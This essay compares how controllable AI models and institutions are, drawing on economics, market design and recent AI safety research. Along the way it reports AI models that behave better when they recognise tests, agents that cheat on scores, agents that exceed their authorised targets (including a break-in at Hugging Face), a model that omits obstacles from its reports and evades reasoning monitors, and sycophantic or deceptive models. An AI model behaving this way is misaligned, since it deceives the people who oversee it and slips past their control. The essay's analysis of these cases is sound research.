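The same commenter thinks the usual comparison is unfair to institutions. Overseeing the US Federal Reserve is much harder than overseeing Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, but the Fed also does far more, so it should be compared with an AI system that could do its job. The Fed broadly pursues its goal of maximum employment and stable prices within legal and ethical limits. Things occasionally go wrong, but not on the scale people fear from a misaligned AI with the same powers. If someone built an AI system that did the Fed's work and accepted correction as well as the Fed does, the commenter writes, people would say the builder had solved alignment. The commenter would extend the argument to armies, universities and large companies.

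Developers found the models of early 2025 manageable partly because those models could do little without supervision. Later models can do much more, so the ease of controlling a chatbot is weak evidence that models in general are easier to control than institutions.

But the Fed's good conduct took decades to develop. Congress founded it in 1913, reorganised it in 1935 after it had failed to stop the bank collapses of the Depression, and gave it explicit goals for employment and prices only in 1977. The example is also limited because the Fed's goal is already acceptable. A tobacco company may pursue its goal just as reliably and mostly within the law, but that doesn't help someone who objects to the goal. To change the Fed's goal, someone would have to persuade Congress, which designed the Fed to resist pressure from others.

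Douglas doubts that a fair standard for the comparison is easy to choose. He also points out that replacing the Fed with an aligned AI would only move the problem, because someone would still have to decide what to align the AI to, either another institution or some way of combining people's preferences, which is itself difficult. The same reasoning applies to models already in use. When OpenAI retrains a model, an institution is steering it, and outsiders who want the model to behave in a way OpenAI doesn't want have to steer OpenAI.

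### Why designers misjudge institutions

Economists and political scientists have their own reasons to doubt that reformers can steer institutions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because millions of people each hold a small part of it. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users economise without having to know why.

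Hayek's argument counts most heavily against the meaning-preserving economy in full-stack alignment, where intermediaries would have to know what benefits millions of customers. Edelman and colleagues could answer that thick models of value are meant to capture that knowledge. But some of it is know-how that people can't put into words, and some concerns conditions that change daily, so interviews would miss a good deal. Hayek objected to central direction, not to rules as such. A regulator needs to know much less to write a rule that lets customers leave an AI assistant and take their data with them than to write one that prescribes what the assistant should do for them. Developers face a similar knowledge problem when they train one model for hundreds of millions of people.

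David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The European Commission faced the difficulty of acting early in 2021, when it proposed an AI Act without rules for the general-purpose models that soon mattered most. Anyone who now wants to change how social media companies earn money faces the difficulty of acting late.

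Collingridge was writing about technologies, so his dilemma also applies to AI models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. Reformers can follow this advice by making institutions easier to reverse, for example with a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

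Without such provisions, institutions usually become harder to reverse as they age. The political scientist Paul Pierson explains why in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), starting from a simple model. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and if the second is red too, the chance rises to 3/4. After many draws, the share of red balls settles down. It can settle anywhere from almost none to almost all, and the first few draws strongly influence where.

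In politics, the added balls correspond to people who learn the existing rules, build careers and businesses around them, and expect others to keep following them. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. Voters can't easily tell which rule caused which result, politicians seldom look far beyond the next election, and those who gain power can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour. Lawmakers also make some rules hard to change because they want to bind their successors.

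His earlier book, *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), contains a good test of how much an institution's age matters. In the 1980s, conservative governments in the United States and Britain both wanted smaller public pensions. American workers' contributions were already paying for current pensioners, so a switch to private savings would have made one generation pay for both those pensions and its own, and the core of the system survived. Britain's earnings-related scheme dated only from 1978, and Margaret Thatcher's government cut it back in 1986. Path dependence is therefore an argument for working on rules for AI agents early, while few firms have built their business around not having them. It also suggests that the way stock markets value companies will be much harder to change, because it is long established.

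### Institutions that economists have designed

Economists have nevertheless designed some institutions deliberately, and several have worked well. Alvin Roth, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics for such work, compared it in *The Economist as Engineer* (2002) to building a suspension bridge. Simple physics explains why the bridge stands up, but engineers must also account for metal fatigue, soil and wind, which they study through tests and earlier bridges. Market designers likewise supplement their theory with laboratory experiments and computer simulations.

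One of Roth's cases is the system that matches new doctors to about 20,000 US hospital posts a year. Doctors and hospitals rank each other, and a computer looks for a *stable* match, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they have. In the basic procedure, each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of posts, and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and the rounds continue until every doctor either has a provisional place or has run out of choices.

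Roth took on the redesign in 1995, after medical students had complained that the existing procedure favoured hospitals. He and Elliott Peranson could test on something close to a copy, using the rankings that doctors and hospitals had submitted in earlier years. When they ran the old and new procedures on those rankings, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different post. They could also learn from Britain, where different regions had tried different procedures and abandoned most of those that produced unstable matches.

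The organisation's board adopted the new design in 1997 and first used it in 1998, less than three years after the work began. A stable match may not exist when couples who want posts near each other take part, but in practice the computer kept finding one. In 2002 a group of doctors sued, claiming that the match held down their pay, and in 2004 Congress passed a law to protect the match.

The US government's auctions of radio spectrum took less time to set up. Congress authorised them in August 1993, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held the first eleven months later, in July 1994. Economists designed an auction in which bidding on every licence stays open until nobody wants to raise any bid, so that companies can assemble licences for neighbouring regions. Researchers tested versions of the rules in laboratory experiments beforehand. But the economist Ronald Coase had argued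 for selling spectrum in 1959, 34 years before Congress authorised it.

Bidders also found weaknesses that the tests had missed. Some used the last digits of their bids to send messages, such as the number of a licence that a rival should leave alone, and the FCC later restricted which amounts they could bid. In a sale that ended in 1996, small firms could pay in instalments. The winners promised about $10 billion, and several couldn't pay. The largest went bankrupt, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on the dispute over its licences until 2003.

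Kidney exchange lets a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swap donors with another such patient. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver simulated these swaps in *Kidney Exchange* (2004), and in the same year New England's transplant centres agreed to a shared programme. No contract can bind a donor to give up a kidney, so surgeons at first operated on everyone in a swap at the same time, which kept the swaps small. Doubts about whether a swap counted as an illegal payment lasted until Congress settled the matter in 2007.

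Hospitals created a more stubborn problem, because they often arranged the easy swaps themselves and sent only their hard-to-match patients to the shared programmes. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* that fixing such failures could increase transplants by 30% to 63%. The design had worked on the simulated patients, but it depended on hospitals that had their own reasons not to take part.

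These cases show that people can engineer institutions, but the conditions were unusually good. Designers could define a stable match precisely and check whether they had one. Most doctors and hospitals already used the match, and the FCC could require anyone who wanted a licence to bid in its auction. The match and the auction both ran repeatedly, so designers could correct faults between rounds. Kidney exchange had no body that could make hospitals take part, which caused its most lasting problem.

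No single body has authority over the whole market for AI assistants, there is no agreed measure of what users gain, and the largest companies profit from the way the market works now. Reformers could still use the method for small changes whose results they can observe, the kind of reform Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom favored.

### How much control training gives developers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study conducted partly at Anthropic, provides the best recent evidence that developers can correct known faults in a model. In the study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier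 research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator before trying again.

For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If training raised a model's rate of telling the truth from 40% to 70%, it would close half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test and none on another, its overall score would be zero. An agent therefore had to improve the model's results on every test to do well. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

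The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one every time, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was typically the best of about 150 that they had tried, whereas a government could not test 150 reforms of a ministry in two days and keep the best one.

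But the faults did not disappear. In two comparison runs on one fault, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Most of the models were also very small. In a trial closer to commercial practice, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten faults at once. The trained model scored 65% in a simulated audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training.

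Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that their tests only approximate how models behave in use. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

All ten faults had tests that the agents could try to pass. But where people can't easily check an answer, Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect automated research to go wrong unnoticed. A body of research could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor AI agents spot, leaving developers wrongly confident that the next model is safe. Control over both models and institutions is therefore limited by how well people can tell whether a change has worked.

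Even a good test loses value if the model can recognise it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models to consider rules against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

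As training went on, however, the models' written reasoning more often mentioned that they were probably in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Companies can game tests too, as Volkswagen did when it sold cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

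OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how much control can vary from one version to the next. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

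The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite in its own testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. One of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done much worse than Astra on OpenAI's test. Both results can be correct because the tests differ, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident.

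The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some respects. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved it in September, before its planned October release. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, still finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits, and that the company planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

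OpenAI had full access to the model and could make as many copies as it liked, yet it still got unwanted side effects that it couldn't immediately explain. It found them before release, though, and could withhold the model. Legislators usually discover a law's side effects after the law is in force.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Few institutions could recover so quickly, but the recovery was incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better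 at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

OpenAI acknowledged in the earlier system card that GPT-6 Astra was itself harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His conclusion is a judgement, but the reported changes in test recognition and monitoring both give it some support.

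Chai offers a general explanation for such trouble. Training rewards outputs that look right to an evaluator, so a model may learn to appear well behaved, and people can check a smaller share of its actions as it works longer on its own. Chai proposes building an AI system from modules that compete for computing resources and lose some of them when they misbehave. Chai thinks designers can't rule out misbehaviour and should try to penalise it and make it detectable and correctable. The design is theoretical, but this standard would suit institutions too.

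### The five questions side by side

The premise that models are easier to control than institutions is still mostly true for a model's developer. OpenAI can copy a model, adjust it and return to an older version far more easily than a government can do the same with a market. The developer's advantage is smallest for inspection. Its advantage in copying is shrinking, because a copy that recognises a test is a poorer guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

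Everyone else depends largely on the developer. A regulator or customer who wants a model changed can't retrain it and has to use contracts, law or public pressure. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), outsiders can retrain their own copies, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The premise therefore gives an AI company a good reason to work on its own models, but it gives outsiders a much weaker reason to choose models over institutions.

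| Question | Institutions | AI models | Easier at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people inspect it? | Partly, through records, interviews and courts, though people can hide their motives | Partly, since developers can read every number but explain only some of the behaviour | Unclear |
| Can they copy it for testing? | Rarely as a whole, though past data, experiments and pilots can help, as in the medical match | Yes, exactly and cheaply, but the model may recognise the test | Models, by a shrinking margin |
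| Can they adjust it in small steps? | Sometimes, when a rule is narrow and its results are easy to measure | Yes, through gradient descent, though correcting one fault can worsen another | Models |
| Can they reverse a change? | With difficulty once people have built their plans around it, more easily if the rule expires | Usually within days if the developer keeps the weights, but not once others have downloaded them | Models that the developer has kept private |
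| Can it resist change? | Yes, when those who benefit lobby, sue or refuse to take part | To a limited degree so far, mainly by evading monitors in some tests, though the developer can refuse outsiders' demands | Models for the developer, neither for outsiders |

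## What aligning models alone leaves unsolved

Supporters of joint redesign can concede that institutions may well be slow and hard to control. They can still argue that better control over models won't make up for this, because a company that can steer its models well still has to decide what to use them for, and it will do whatever its customers, investors and rivals push it to do.

### Whose goals an aligned system serves

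Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of alignment. *Direct alignment*, which is close to intent alignment, means that an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on other people. *Social alignment* means that the system pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. The two differ when there are externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

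In one example, a developer builds a recommender to maximise engagement and then learns that it has made users more polarised. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he carries on anyway, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. The software is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which failure had occurred by testing the software alone.

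People disagree about what they want, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no voting method can always combine individual rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet a few basic standards of fairness. Korinek and Balwit therefore don't require a socially aligned system to follow a complete social ranking. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C, but people are split between B and C. The system must not choose B or C when it could choose A, but social alignment doesn't determine how it should choose between B and C. A socially aligned system can also impose some externalities. For example, a firm that wins customers harms its rivals, and most societies allow this.

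Laws and customs already restrain operators, which gives their AI systems some social alignment by default. This protection fails when an operator breaks the rules or when a new ability makes the rules outdated. Surveillance used to need so much labour that governments reserved it for important suspects. Once AI greatly reduced that labour, the old limit disappeared and legislators had to consider writing a new one. Enforcing an existing rule is usually quicker than making a new one, so it matters which kind of failure a reformer faces.

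Casper applies similar reasoning to catastrophes. He sets two conditions for alignment to be enough: its systemic effects must be harmless, and the people in control must be reliably responsible. He doubts the second because he expects transformative AI to spread, as earlier powerful technologies did, so that some leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He compares this with nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved "nuclear alignment", since the technology reliably makes energy or destroys cities when its users want it to, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of the institutions that hold the weapons. Casper adds that progress on alignment can increase some risks because it speeds up AI development and makes misuse more effective.

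The nuclear comparison shows that control over a technology doesn't make it safe. It is less useful for judging how much of the danger from AI comes from operators, because AI agents, unlike bombs, can go beyond their instructions, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Casper thinks existing alignment techniques are more likely than not good enough, but the incidents of 2026 make this harder to believe. His two conditions don't depend on this view, because even if alignment proves very difficult, solving it would still leave open who controls the aligned systems and what those systems do together.

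### What competition for an audience does to a model

Researchers can test whether market rewards change a model's behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

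GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose a message. With one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. With a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict each audience member's thoughts. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

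To measure success, El and Zou set the trained model against the original one:

gain = share of contests the trained model won − 50%

They then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback, with each gain beside the change in false or misleading claims from the same training run.

| Setting and model | Gain (percentage points) | Behaviour | Before training | After training |
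|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

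Before training, one model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the pitch described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't support. In another example, a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths when the article had reported at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose by about a tenth, and both models became more likely to encourage harmful behaviour on social media. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

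El and Zou write in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Some of the percentages also reflect very few messages. For Qwen's sales pitches, the increase from 0.91% to 1.27% means about thirteen pitches in 1,024 instead of about nine. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

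Competition pushes models toward what the audience rewards, so the harms it increases also depend on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, income and similar details, the trained models again won more contests. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

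Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to its result with the simulated audience. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show how buyers would react to the false claims. A buyer can return a watch case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review, but simulated customers can't do this because they never receive the product. El and Zou accept that real users might reduce the effect by punishing fabrication.

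Even with these limits, the experiment shows how a company could end up with a deceptive model without wanting one, just by training it for sales and not looking closely at how it achieved them. An instruction to be truthful may not help much if training rewards something else. But Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already bans deceptive sales practices in the US. In the sales setting, the public would mainly need better enforcement of that law, which is a much smaller reform than redesigning the market.

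### How user approval changed GPT-4o

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. When OpenAI trains a model, it scores responses with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier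 conversations made the problem worse.

OpenAI also based its decision to release the update on user approval. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as the wrong call.

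The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version by Tuesday and that paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would give more weight to its expert testers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

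Supporters and critics of joint redesign can both cite this case. A measure of user approval helped make the model flattering, and OpenAI then released it because users approved of it, much as supporters would expect. Critics can point out that OpenAI repaired the damage within a week, without any new law. OpenAI's account also contains no evidence that anyone made the model flattering to raise revenue. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong, so a company that cared only about quality would want the data too.

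The company probably fixed the fault quickly in large part because it was obvious. People notice when a chatbot praises a terrible idea, and they post screenshots. A chatbot that kept them talking ten minutes longer than they intended would produce good usage figures and few complaints, so the company would have much less reason to look for a fault.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

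Rivals can influence a company as strongly as users can. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without this promise.

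In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admits that the thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND judges its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible".

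Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious company loses its ability to do safety research. No company wants to pause alone, even if every company might prefer that all of them pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen.

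Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all its competitors with similarly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay until it can show the same. In April, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to doing so.

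The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, since the policy's second version, a footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger burdensome duties or a pause. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only internally. Williams and Freund therefore think an honest retreat is better than a promise the company wouldn't have kept, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

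No improvement in Claude's training would have settled whether Anthropic should pause or continue, because even a perfectly obedient model leaves that choice to its developer. Anthropic also earns more if it continues, which is a reason to be cautious about its claim that a pause would make the world less safe. Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei's later call for mandatory testing does some of this.

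The episode supports the worry behind the strong version of joint redesign, that a reform in one layer won't last if the neighbouring layers stay the same. It supports the tractability objection equally well, because Anthropic gave up the reform after 29 months even though it had wanted the reform, written it and needed nobody's permission to keep it.

### Whether people could lose influence with every system aligned

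*Gradual disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his co-authors, takes the argument furthest. It starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. Votes, strikes and boycotts give people some direct control over institutions, but this dependence also protects people when those methods fail.

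As AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, institutions will need people less. A firm that replaces its staff saves money, and a government that replaces its officials gets faster decisions. Each choice may be sensible, and competitors who refuse may fall behind. The effects reinforce one another. People who earn less have less influence over politics, governments that depend less on their taxes have less reason to listen to them, and as AI systems produce more of the culture, people may come to accept the change because of it. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI system disobeys its operator.

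Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably in part because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If the comparison is fair, much depends on how strong institutions are before the change begins.

The main criticism is that aligned AI would give people the means to resist. The commenter who doubted that the problem would persist if alignment were cheap probably had this in mind. An aligned assistant could warn its user that a proposed law would weaken ordinary people, and could help organise opposition to it. Shareholders would also keep their shares and could instruct their companies to act in their interest.

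This reply works less well for someone with no job and no shares, who would have good advice but little to bargain with. Advice also doesn't remove the competitive pressure, since every manager may understand where automation is leading and still be unable to stop alone. *Gradual disempowerment*, however, assumes that AI will replace most human work and that voters won't use their remaining power to prevent the outcome. The process may also be slow, since firms have adopted AI gradually so far. As evidence that model-only alignment is insufficient, the paper is weaker than the sales experiment or the GPT-4o episode, because it describes a future that nobody has observed. It still matters because the loss would be so large and so hard to reverse.

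### What developers can do without reforming anyone

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in the first reply to Casper's essay that few people who work on alignment claim it is enough. He names several researchers and organisations that constantly discuss governance and competitive pressure, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has left technical research to work on governance. Casper answers that he judges people by what they do, and that most of those working on a few major technical topics behave as though alignment were enough. Byrnes finds this circular, since people who work on technical problems are by definition doing technical work. Another commenter does technical work because it suits his skills, but donates almost entirely to governance.

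Byrnes also made the earlier comparison with virus laboratories, in which better containment is worth inventing even if some laboratories ignore it. He thinks humanity can avoid extinction only if either it never builds superintelligent AI, or researchers find adequate safety practices *and* everyone who matters follows them. Casper replies that he too is glad strict containment protocols exist, but he objects that leading companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

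A more practical counter-reply is that developers can build social limits into the models. Korinek and Balwit argue that rules for AI systems can partly make up for an operator who ignores society's rules. An unethical lender, for instance, has less room to discriminate if its software must pass a test for bias, and an algorithm is easier to test than hundreds of loan officers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, contain such limits. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their operators tell them to.

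Aligning models alone can achieve a lot quickly. If a developer trains its model to refuse to invent product features, the model will refuse for every seller that uses it, even if the sellers' incentives don't change. El and Zou encountered a similar limit when OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content. But they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention, and they could still run the election experiment on open models.

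Developers' limits are therefore most useful when the harm would benefit the developer's customers and not the developer itself. When a limit costs the developer money, the position is different. A company that cared only about profit would keep a limit if

chance that outsiders notice its removal × cost to the company if they do > gain from removing it

Outsiders were almost certain to notice GPT-4o's flattery, which also threatened people's trust in the product. They would be much less likely to notice if a model merely prolonged conversations, and the company might gain more from it. The formula is too pessimistic about real companies, because their staff also care about other things, but it explains why a published specification can't replace outside pressure. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the faulty update went out, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals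 wasn't enough without strong tests for them.

Competition also limits this approach, because customers who dislike one developer's restrictions can switch to another model or retrain an open one. Obedience to the law protects people only where a suitable law exists. A perfectly law-abiding system would carry out cheap mass surveillance in a country that had not banned it. Korinek and Balwit therefore expect society to build institutions that set the rules for AI systems. Social limits in models reduce how much institutions need to change, but somebody still has to decide on the limits and check that developers keep them.

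### The gap between need and feasibility

The need for institutional change doesn't show that it is achievable. For example, a developer may need RAND's highest security level, which is meant to protect against the most capable states, and have no way to reach it. Anthropic calls effective government action on AI safety "both necessary and achievable". The argument about competition supports the claim that such action is necessary. To show that it is also achievable, Anthropic would have to show that governments are likely to act, and it reports that they have moved slowly.

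Need does affect how people should divide their effort. Byrnes's view that safety requires both good practices and people who follow them suggests a simple model:

chance of a good outcome = chance that developers can align their models × chance that institutions then use them well

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is 80% for models and 20% for institutions. The chance of a good outcome is then 16%. Raising the figure for models by ten percentage points would increase that to 18% (90% × 20%), while raising the figure for institutions by ten points would increase it to 24% (80% × 30%). The second gain is four times as large, so work on models would be the better choice only if the same effort raised their figure by more than four times as many points. Someone who thinks alignment is the harder problem can swap the two starting figures and reach the opposite conclusion.

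The critic's best answer is that extra effort would hardly raise the figure for institutions. If the figure stayed at 20% regardless of effort, work on institutions would achieve nothing, however badly people needed it. But even perfect alignment would then raise the chance of a good outcome to only 20%. Byrnes's other option, never building the most powerful systems, might look more attractive, but stopping every developer from building them would require strong institutions.

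## Which smaller institutional changes are within reach

One premise of the objection is that joint redesign needs large institutions to change before AI does serious harm. This premise may not apply to a reform that needs only one legislature or a handful of companies to act, as long as the reform does enough good by itself.

### Small steps and thresholds

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for limited reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian social engineers, who work from a blueprint for a whole society, with piecemeal ones, who design or repair single institutions such as unemployment insurance. Popper thought people could agree on the worst evils around them far more easily than on an ideal society. He also thought reformers learn best from limited changes. If a small reform fails, the damage is modest and the cause is fairly clear,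 but someone who changes everything at once can't tell which change produced which result.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He observed that officials compare a few options close to existing policy, and that they often agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose. A bank that fears hackers and a charity that fears human extinction can support the same reporting rule for AI companies without first having the shared account of values that Edelman and colleagues hope to provide. Twenty years later, he added that a quick series of small changes can alter more than an occasional big one.

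Paul Schulman, also a political scientist, replied in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975) that some policies achieve almost nothing below a certain size. His main example was the American space programme, where funding half of a moon landing would not have produced half of the benefit.

A reformer can therefore ask whether half of a reform would bring roughly half of its benefit. Incident reporting does well on this test, since one state's reports can warn people everywhere. An agreement to slow AI development does badly, because it achieves little if one leading company stays out. Nevertheless, in September 2026 state lawmakers Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development and let outsiders verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).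 The three had written their states' main AI safety laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than "the current speed of government action".

Those laws are among the limited measures that lawmakers and companies have tried since 2022.

| Measure | What it does | Introduced | Signed or announced | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (revised) | Makes software makers liable for harm from defects | September 2022 | October 2024 | For products put on sale after 9 December 2026 |
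| California SB 53 | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Sets similar duties | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
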